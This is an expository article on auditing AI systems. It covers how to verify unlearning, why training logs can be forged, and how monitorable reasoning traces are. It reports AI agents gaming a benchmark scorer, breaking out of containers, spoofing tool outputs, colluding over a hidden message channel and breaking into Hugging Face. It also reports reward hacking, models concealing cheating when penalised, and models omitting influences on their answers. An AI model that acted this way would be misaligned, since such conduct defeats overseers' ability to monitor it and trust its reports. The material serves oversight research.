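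$$g_d = \text{accuracy}_d(\text{memorised vs paraphrase}) - \text{accuracy}_d(\text{paraphrase vs paraphrase}).$$

Averaged over layers, this was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B. Not all of it reflects memory, since in a seven-passage version of the test, Pythia-70M scored 0.32 and a copy with random, untrained weights still scored 0.19. However, the untrained copy's signal was strongest in the first layer and vanished by the last.

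The clearest evidence that a model can stop reciting text it still encodes comes from a tiny four-layer model that Rupa and Andy trained to recite one planted sentence. They traced the recitation to a single component and edited only that component, which cut the probability of the sentence from 1 to about 0.0001. A probe still identified the sentence perfectly, as it did after each of five published unlearning methods, four of which had stopped the recitation.

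In a version with nine planted secrets, they trained the model to imitate one that had never learned the secrets. Its recall of them fell to almost nothing and its general performance matched the other model's, but the probe was still right 92% of the time, compared with at most 66% on the model that had never learned them. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a student model that already knew Korean relearned it quickly, even after copying a teacher model that didn't know it.

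The same comparison on Pythia-70M is much less convincing. The probe's accuracy was between 86% and 93% after each of four unlearning methods. But when Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing for the probe to find, its best accuracy across the later layers still reached 93% about one time in twenty.

They then turned the probe into an unlearning method, probe-geometry alignment. It trains the model to make memorised passages $m_i$ and their paraphrases $c_i$ look alike along the one direction $\hat w_d$ that the probe reads at each chosen layer:

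$$L = L_{\text{general}} + \frac{\lambda}{N|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{A}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat w_d^{\top}\big[h_d(m_i) - h_d(c_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $h_d$ denotes the activations at layer $d$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen layers, $N$ is the number of pairs, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and $L_{\text{general}}$ protects ordinary language ability. On Pythia-70M, this made each token of the memorised passages about 26 times less likely on average and did modest damage elsewhere.

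A new probe on the last layer then scored 0%. This score doesn't show complete erasure, because reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct. Auditors should therefore report $\max(\text{accuracy}, 1 - \text{accuracy})$, which here was 100%, and compare it with the result for shuffled labels.

The method had aligned only the activations at the last token of each passage. When Rupa and Andy averaged over all the tokens instead, a simple probe scored 91% to 96% in the middle layers. Extending the training to these averages lowered the simple probe's score to 55% at one layer, but a more flexible classifier still reached 79%. A developer who knows which probe the auditor will use can train against it, so a failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier fails at the layers and positions tested.

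A successful probe is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show that an attacker could recover the text. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction from one layer, most of the signal at that layer disappeared, but the model kept reciting, so the signal the probe detects is not what produces the text. Relearning tests, such as Deeb and Roger's, come closer to showing whether an attacker could recover it.

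### The same weights by two routes

All these tests examine the finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining the model cannot show whether a company used a particular item, because training with or without the item can produce the same weights.

The simplest case is a duplicate. If two customers forwarded the same newsletter, a model trained on one copy is the same as a model trained on the other. Thudi and colleagues show that something similar can happen with different data. Training usually proceeds in batches, and each step moves the weights by the average of what the examples in the batch call for:

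$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t, x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient for one example $x_i$. In a large batch, differences between examples average out. If the single-example steps $\eta \nabla L$ vary around the typical step with total variance $\sigma^2$, the chance that a batch's step differs from the typical step by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two large batches with no examples in common can therefore have nearly the same effect.

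A dishonest company can use this to forge its records. Suppose it keeps a training log with the examples used in each step and the weights before and after, and a regulator checks the log by repeating steps. The regulator has to accept small discrepancies because different hardware rounds numbers differently. For each step that used the customer's emails, the company finds a batch without them that has nearly the same effect and logs that batch instead, so the log passes without any change to the weights.

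Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each step, they drew random batches that left out the target image and kept the best match. With 1,000 images per batch, the substitute's weights were within about 0.000001 of the recorded ones. Even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below 0.0001.

They conclude that a company can only prove that it ran a particular procedure, and that an outsider has to audit it. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets a company prove which calculation it ran on which data. That isn't enough, because the company could use the emails to find the substitute batches, then run the calculation on those and prove that it did. An auditor would also have to control where the data came from.

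The argument against relying on weights alone is sound, but it is much less clear how easily a company could forge a language model's training log. Language models train on large batches, which makes forgery easier, but they also have vastly more weights to match. Whether a forgery succeeds also depends on how much error the regulator tolerates. If repeated steps had to match exactly, an error of 0.000001 would expose it.

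### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* proposes repeating the training exactly. Abdullah X treats training as a program that gives the same result whenever it runs with the same inputs, and logs what is needed to repeat it. For each microbatch (a small group of examples that the computer processes together), the log uses 32 bytes to store a code for the examples and their order, the random seed, the learning rate, a step counter, a marker for when the weights change, the number of examples and a checksum. A separate, protected file links each code to its examples.

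To remove the customer's emails, the company would:

1. search the training data for near-copies of the emails and add them to the forget set;
2. load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state, from before the model first saw any of this data;
3. repeat every later step with the logged seeds and learning rates, leaving out the forget set;
4. skip any step that has no examples left.

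After erasure, the model should match, bit for bit, a model trained on the remaining data with the same settings. Training has to sum the gradients in each batch rather than average them, because removing one example from an average would change the weight of all the others.

The log takes only about 26 megabytes for 800,000 microbatches, but each checkpoint takes about 13 gigabytes for a model with 1.3 billion weights and 130 gigabytes for one with 13 billion. Keeping a hundred checkpoints of the larger model would take 13 terabytes. The company also has to store the retained training data, keep the same type and number of processors and the same software versions, and switch off some faster forms of arithmetic.

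Computing time is the larger problem. The maximum delay given in *Unlearning at Scale*, the time between two checkpoints, applies only to data that first appeared after the latest checkpoint. If ten emails are scattered at random through a training run, the earliest appears on average about 9% of the way in, and the company has to repeat the other 91%. If it keeps only recent checkpoints, as the design typically does, it has to restart from the beginning.

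The evidence so far comes from very small experiments. The test that produced identical weights ran on an ordinary processor and replayed two updates. In the 200-step run with 2,009 texts, the weights did not match because some of the 45 texts had already influenced the checkpoint. The experiments do not show that the method works when training runs on many graphics processors at once, where small differences in the order of operations can change the result. The guarantee also doesn't cover compressed versions of the model, and reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs, would require more logging.

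If replay did work at full scale, it would partly answer Thudi and colleagues, because a regulator could rerun the steps and require identical weights. They would still have to trust the starting checkpoint or replay the run that produced it, which could mean repeating the whole training.

### Dangerous knowledge

The customer's complaint is about the model's history, because the company used her emails and has to undo that. With weapons knowledge, only what the model can do matters, and two models with identical weights can do the same things. If training without a certain virology paper could have produced the same weights, leaving the paper out would not reliably have made the model safer. So Thudi and colleagues' argument, which rules out proof from the weights in the customer's case, matters little here, and the weights are the right thing to test.

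An audit of the training process can mislead, because a company might prove that it retrained a model without 500 listed papers even though the model learned the same techniques from other texts.

Testing the weights can't conclusively prove forgetting either, because nobody can try every prompt and every form of further training. But auditors can measure how much effort an attack takes and compare it with the effort needed on a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models allow this comparison for biology. A trustworthy record of the training data also makes it more likely that attacks fail because the knowledge is absent rather than because the attackers were unskilled.

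Bogen and colleagues add that danger depends on the user as well as the model. Someone with most of a recipe for a toxic molecule may be missing only one reaction, and an explanation of that reaction can be harmless by itself. Testing the model alone would miss this, so auditors also need to measure how much the model helps people with different levels of training.

### What the word should cover

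Researchers use "unlearning" for both problems, but Yoon, Jun and No would reserve the term for removing the influence of a specified set of training data, judged against a model retrained without that data. They classify NPO as suppression and RMU as obfuscation, and they say WMDP measures whether a method has weakened a capability. They complain that researchers promise deletion in a paper's introduction and then report only that the model stopped answering. If retraining a leading model is too expensive, they argue, researchers should name a substitute standard or make a weaker claim. They would accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each came with its own test.

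Bogen and colleagues also distinguish removal from suppression but put less value on removal. They think that many people who ask for unlearning care mainly about what a model outputs, and that research meant to influence policy might do better to focus on outputs. Since neither removal nor suppression is likely to become perfect soon, they suggest that regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps.

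Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, start from what people are owed. They distinguish never having known something (or forgetting it exactly), forgetting it imperfectly, and knowing it without acting on it. In one of their examples, a model links the name of Dorian, an invented man, to false accusations of fraud. Approximate unlearning might leave traces of the link, while a filter would leave the whole link in place. They compare a filter to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to look at the records. Even if the promise is reliable, citizens can object to the state having them.

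The narrow definition fits the cases of Dorian and the customer with the emails, and it would make claims of deletion easier to check, but it is the wrong standard for weapons knowledge. If a model retrained without the listed papers could still explain how to alter a pathogen, a model that had perfectly unlearned those papers should be able to explain it too. Developers who want to prevent that need a different standard.

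Cost does not fully explain why companies so rarely remove data exactly. Aslam and colleagues point out that Stability AI trained version 2.0 of its Stable Diffusion image generator from scratch after removing explicit images from the training data. The company left in work by artists who had objected to having it used. The earlier version, trained on both, is still in circulation.

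## What can auditors learn from logged reasoning traces?

Testing a model's weights can show what the model is able to do, but an auditor often wants to know why a system did one particular thing. Suppose a coding agent's activity log records that it switched off a failing test while trying to repair a program. The agent may have mistaken the test for an outdated one, its instructions may have allowed it to skip slow tests, or it may have failed to repair the program and wanted to hide that. The log entry is the same in all three cases, but the developer should clarify the task in the first, do nothing in the second, and find out whether training has taught the model to cheat in the third. If the reasoning trace contains a line such as "can't fix this, disable the check", the developer knows that the third explanation is the right one.

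*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes three points at which auditors can use traces. Before release, they run a model through test scenarios and have time to read what it wrote. During use, an automated monitor, usually another language model, reads the trace alongside the model's actions and must quickly decide whether to block a step or call a person. After an incident, investigators know that something went wrong and can search the whole record, but they are too late to prevent the harm.

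### Why a model might write down that it is cheating

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, which usually rewards only the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training therefore shapes the reasoning trace only insofar as the trace affects the result, and puts little pressure on the model to leave out anything that would look bad.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere base their case for preserving readable traces on this fact. They cite experiments, including some by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which models that exploited flaws in their reward often wrote openly that they were doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". A monitor that reads such lines can catch cheating that a monitor of actions alone would miss.

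Penalising a model for writing such things can teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task succeeds 30% of the time, a cheat always passes the tests, and passing earns 1 point. The developer subtracts 1 point whenever the monitor finds cheating in the trace. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, more than the $1 - 1 = 0$ for open cheating, but cheating without mentioning it earns the full point. Once the model happens to try this, training reinforces it, and the model keeps cheating without leaving evidence in the trace. Korbak and colleagues, again citing Baker and colleagues, warn that training on the trace risks making it a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions.

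Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful traces. The first is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in words even when they don't need to, though training could easily remove this habit. The second is necessity. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers, and within that pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To feed a late result back into an early layer, the model has to write a token and read it again, so a long enough chain of reasoning steps must go through the text. Because models learn from human writing, people can by default read that text.

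This argument applies much better to planning a long cyberattack than to a harmful act that takes no planning, such as pasting a password into a public file. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part happens in the activations. Korbak and colleagues accept both limits. They also say that nobody knows how much of the monitors' success so far comes from models having to write out their reasoning and how much from their habit of doing so.

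They recommend that developers test how readable their models' traces are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If readability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint. But they would accept a small loss of readability in exchange for a large improvement in the model's behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, similarly recommends that developers, other things being equal, avoid training traces to "look nice" and prefer designs that need written reasoning. These are recommendations that explicitly allow exceptions, so a company under commercial pressure can depart from them without breaking any promise.

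### How to measure monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. The definition comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a trace can leave out most of what produced an answer and still contain the line an auditor needs.

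The most direct test gives an agent chances to misbehave in a setting where the researchers know what it did, then counts how often a monitor catches it. Korbak and colleagues also list indirect tests:

- Another model rates how clear and coherent the traces are.
- The model attempts hard tasks without writing any reasoning. If it succeeds, it could also keep its reasoning out of the trace.
- Researchers alter a trace and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the trace may be decoration.

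*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable model can use to score a trace for legibility and coverage, which is roughly how much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains. A high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch misbehaviour, because a clear account of the harmless part of a task would also score well.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a monitor may miss something. The trace may lack the information, the trace may contain it in a form that readers can't follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear trace. A better monitor solves only the last problem. The paper also reports that developers can train a model to be easier to monitor, which suggests that leaving traces alone is not the only way to protect them. It is still unknown how well these gains survive further training or a model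 that tries to evade the monitor. OpenAI expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

### What 1,300 transcripts revealed about a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another. Some got stuck on impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. One wrote in its trace, "Could communicate via cache names!" These agents had found that they could create folders in a shared software cache and use the folder names as messages.

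About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning trace. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

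The investigators first had to find out how complete these records were. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, which covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check this set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see the time.

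The traces changed the explanation of the attack, which OpenAI had first reported as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

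This would have been very hard to work out from an activity log alone. The log would have recorded agents downloading private data about the benchmark, which looks like theft of answers. The false belief that made the attack seem worthwhile appeared in the agents' reasoning traces and their messages to one another.

To compare motives across many agents, Wijk and colleagues took the 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. They had AI analysts read the transcripts and tag every reason each agent gave.

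| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two figures are too close to show which motive mattered more. When the analysts chose one main motive per agent, they classified about 60% as interest in the scorer and 30% as interest in solutions or other agents' attempts. This split is uncertain too, because an agent might want to see another's attempt to learn how the scorer had judged it, and the investigators had no time to check the tags closely. The message board provides better support. Most of its activity in the day and a half before the attack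 went into ways of making a cheat look legitimate, which matches what the agents wrote in private.

The traces also make it unlikely that the agents simply misunderstood what they were allowed to do. In a smaller sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often acknowledged that their task didn't permit what they were doing. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account.

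### Traces as a check on the activity log

The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Some broke out of their containers, the closed environments they ran in, and tampered with the software that carries out their commands. They could then appear to run one command while running another. In one test, an agent issued a command to print "REAL", and the transcript recorded the output "SPOOFTEST".

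The investigators found clear evidence of false tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and agents discussed the results in their traces. The traces helped expose errors in the activity log, which people usually treat as the more reliable record. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. Traces may reveal less in a system where agents expect people to read them.

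Other false entries may have gone undetected. An early search for deception missed this kind of tampering entirely, and a later one missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. If an agent falsified its transcript well enough, no search would detect it. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, because they saw crude tests but no more skilled attempts that fell short of a perfect forgery.

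### What the investigators could not establish

A serious limitation is that Wijk and colleagues could not question the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The traces contain the reasons that agents wrote down, but to test whether a reason drove the attack, a researcher would have to rerun the episode with one thing changed. For example, the researcher could tell the agents that nobody would check their transcripts and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. Tan and colleagues' method for finding poisoned memories relies on this sort of replay.

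The records also had gaps. Technical resets had wiped parts of many transcripts, some transcripts seemed to end too early, and agents had exchanged some messages elsewhere. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They could understand most of what they had, but marked passages in several paraphrased traces as uncertain.

Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The AI analysts made errors that people caught only much later. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless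 description. The analyst reading its transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model was lying to protect other agents, but doubt they would have noticed.

Using a different company's model would have reduced this risk, though different models can miss the same problems. A sample that people read in full, without an AI choosing the passages, would have been a more independent check but would have covered very little.

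OpenAI also limited the questions and the dates, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators were not to determine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that an investigation on such terms was not truly independent. That is a fair objection to any claim that the investigation cleared OpenAI, but it does less to undermine the findings about motive, which are unflattering to the company. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

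### Nine real alarms among a thousand

Reading traces as they appeared might have exposed the agents earlier. On June 26, an agent that had gained administrator access to the software cache wrote in its trace that other agents were using the system as a bulletin board. OpenAI began a security investigation only on July 5, after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. It wiped the messages and restarted the tests on July 7, but agents were communicating again the next day. The June trace is an obvious warning in hindsight, but a live monitor would have had to pick it out from a vast number of ordinary ones.

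The arithmetic of rare events makes this hard. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents, of which 10 do something seriously wrong. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones, which sounds excellent. It produces

$$0.90 \times 10 = 9 \text{ true alarms} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01 \times 99{,}990 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false ones.}$$

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and one bad run raises no alarm. Checking every alarm for 15 minutes takes about 250 hours, or more than six weeks of one person's work. Even then, 15 minutes is very little time to review a transcript of a million tokens. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time, so staff may well stop looking carefully.

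Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last bad run. If the rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, there are about 100 false alarms, and one alarm in twelve is real. The company could also keep the 1% rate and pass the flagged runs to a slower, more expensive monitor. If the second monitor keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, people have to review about 58 runs, of which 8 are bad. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both are copies of the same model, they will probably misjudge the same traces.

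People don't have to review every alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms is still useful when the system can easily discard a suspicious action and have the model generate another. A thousand unnecessary retries do little harm, but the same monitor may be useless if its alarms suspend accounts or cancel medical orders, because those mistakes would do a great deal of harm.

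The burden also depends on how common the bad behaviour is. Wijk and colleagues say only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 2.4% of them, and the same monitor would raise about 1,080 true alarms and 490 false ones. Many of the true alarms would mention the same cache, so a reviewer could recognise them as one event, whereas a lone agent doing something unusual would be much harder to find.

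Even the 90% figure is hard to get in practice, because a company can count the bad runs its monitor caught but not the ones it missed. It can plant known examples or have a team try to get past the monitor, then measure how many go undetected. That measurement covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the team thought to try.

In the Hugging Face investigation, people could still check some of the flagged transcripts by hand. One automated search for agents that had considered warning a human about what was happening returned ten hits from about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators judged between three and six of the hits to be genuine, and none of those agents had warned anyone.

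## When do reasoning traces mislead the auditor?

Suppose a coding agent switches off a failing test, and its reasoning trace contains only a remark that the test looks outdated. An auditor who believes the remark could be wrong about why the agent did it. The agent may have followed a senior engineer's comment in the code without mentioning it. It may have decided to cheat without writing that down, because such a simple decision needs no written steps. Or it may have left out the real reason because it expected someone to read the trace.

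### Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

A model's reasoning traces are faithful if they reflect what actually produced its answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that showing traces are faithful does not show that a monitor can catch anything, and that a monitor's success does not show that the traces are faithful.

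In one experiment, researchers had DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, analyse code for security flaws. They found a direction in its activations that indicated whether the trace identified a flaw, then held the activations constant along that direction while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is weak evidence that the written step is connected to the computation, since a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

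A jury of three OpenAI models then labelled each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It matched the human label 42% of the time, while labelling everything "correct" would have scored 53%. It recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses by DeepSeek-14B and two larger models. In one of the analyses it missed, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for it. The jury accepted this claim unanimously, but it is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string stop at the same null character. A human expert given the same material agreed with the original human labels far more often than the jury did.

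In their other experiment, a model answered factual questions that came with a hint that an authority favoured a certain answer. A monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed, but a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the trace may not have helped. Seven methods of searching for a compact mechanism inside the model found none, so the faithfulness of these traces remains unverified.

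Neither experiment is a clean demonstration, since one had little evidence of faithfulness and the monitor didn't need the trace in the other. But the argument doesn't depend on them, because even a perfectly faithful account of a security flaw is useless to a monitor that can't follow it, and an incomplete trace can still reveal cheating.

Li, Ma and colleagues therefore want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to state which property they tested, what material they examined, and which steps they only assumed. The material matters because AI companies often release a summary of the reasoning trace rather than the trace itself. A summary may omit hesitations and self-corrections, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, so it can mislead an outside auditor even if the raw trace would not.

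### Influences that the trace omits

The best-known test of omission also uses hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, its trace mentioned the hint an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The test probably shows traces at their least informative, because both models are now old and following a hint takes almost no reasoning.

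That experiment measured influences missing from the trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether text in the trace affects the answer, and whether models acknowledge it afterwards. They gave three open models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that nearly always appeared (Einstein, in this example). They planted a sentence at the start of the trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (for example, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

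| Model | Item listed with no hint | Item listed after extreme / plausible hint | Hint disclosed when asked: extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

These traces affected the answers, since the planted text clearly changed them. When asked, the models usually gave a different, reasonable-sounding reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The disclosure figures are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked every model that received a hint, including those that had listed the item anyway. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out in 56.4% of the plausible-hint cases, so it may have disclosed the hint in as many as $35.3/56.4 \approx 63\%$ of those cases. The same correction barely changes the results for extreme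 hints.

An auditor with the raw trace would have seen the planted sentence at once. The model's later explanation was unreliable, so auditors should read the original trace rather than ask the model for its reasons. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not question the agents responsible, but these results suggest the agents' answers would have been poor evidence anyway.

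A trace can also contain a complete argument that does not lead to the answer. People can rarely check this reliably in ordinary prose, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses invented school mathematics problems that a program can check step by step. The researchers trained a small model of 124 million weights on correct solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems.

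A reasoning trace can reach the right answer through a wrong derivation. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, a solution has to add the number of glands to another number. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the same total. The checker rejects this trace because it tracks which quantity each step uses as well as its value.

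At 15 operations, the model answered 98.8% of problems correctly, and only 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of its correct answers (750 of 2,376) came with an invalid trace. Just over half of the invalid traces contained no mistake in form or arithmetic, so a reader who did not compare them with the problem would have found nothing wrong.

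The researchers trained the model only on valid solutions and gave it no incentive to hide anything. The model is also tiny compared with a commercial one, and an invalid derivation is a different problem from a concealed motive. But the result is a good reason not to assume that traces that were reliable on familiar tasks will remain reliable on harder ones.

### Problems solved without writing

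The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked how hard a problem new models can solve without writing out any reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's report on these tests, finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

According to a Chinese news article about the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These results cover only mathematics, and a model that can do a long calculation without writing it out can't necessarily plan a long deception that way.

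OpenAI studied the causes in its November 2026 work on monitorability across a model's life, and linked unwritten reasoning to pretraining and architecture. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Researchers measure the result by perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token and $T$ is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, and OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing. This makes sense, because text often states a result without the working, and a model can predict the result only by doing some of the work internally.

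If this relationship holds, developers weaken monitoring by making models better at predicting text, which is what they first train them to do. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading company to publish figures for its own models, as OpenAI has done. The evidence is correlational, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from perplexity itself and how much from other improvements made at the same time.

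### Reasoning in hidden states

Architecture matters because Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring depends partly on the fixed number of layers in an ordinary transformer. A looped transformer relaxes this limit by running some of its layers several times for each token. If a model has 30 layers and runs the middle 20 three times, each token passes through $10 + 3 \times 20 = 70$ layers of computation before the model has to write anything.

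Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a small open model of this kind. The company also released a research version with an adjustable number of loops. Without writing out its reasoning, this version could solve problems rated at 16 seconds of work with one pass through the looped layers, and 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had trained with. With more loops, its traces became shorter but stayed legible, and it was no more prone to sabotage in tests. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one small model, and shorter traces still give an auditor less to examine.

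According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is also a looped transformer. After its release, rumours spread that it was hiding its reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, asks whether looping has anything to do with that. Looping reduces how much the model needs to write in its trace, but it doesn't conceal what the model does write.

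A model could go further and stop using words between steps. In latent reasoning, it passes a list of numbers from its last layer into the next step without first choosing a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits of information, while a list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits. The model may not use all that capacity, but the difference shows why developers might prefer latent reasoning. An auditor would have no text to read, as with agent memories stored as vectors.

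The experts interviewed for Taylor's *Loss of Oversight* report disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt it, since Thinking Machines Lab advertises its looped model partly on reaching answers with fewer tokens. But models learn to reason in words from an enormous amount of human writing, and no comparable collection exists for reasoning in vectors. Written reasoning also helps developers find faults in their own products. The looped models released in 2026 are a compromise, since they do more hidden computation for each token but still produce readable text in between. Their success does not show whether developers will abandon the text altogether.

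### Models that control what they write

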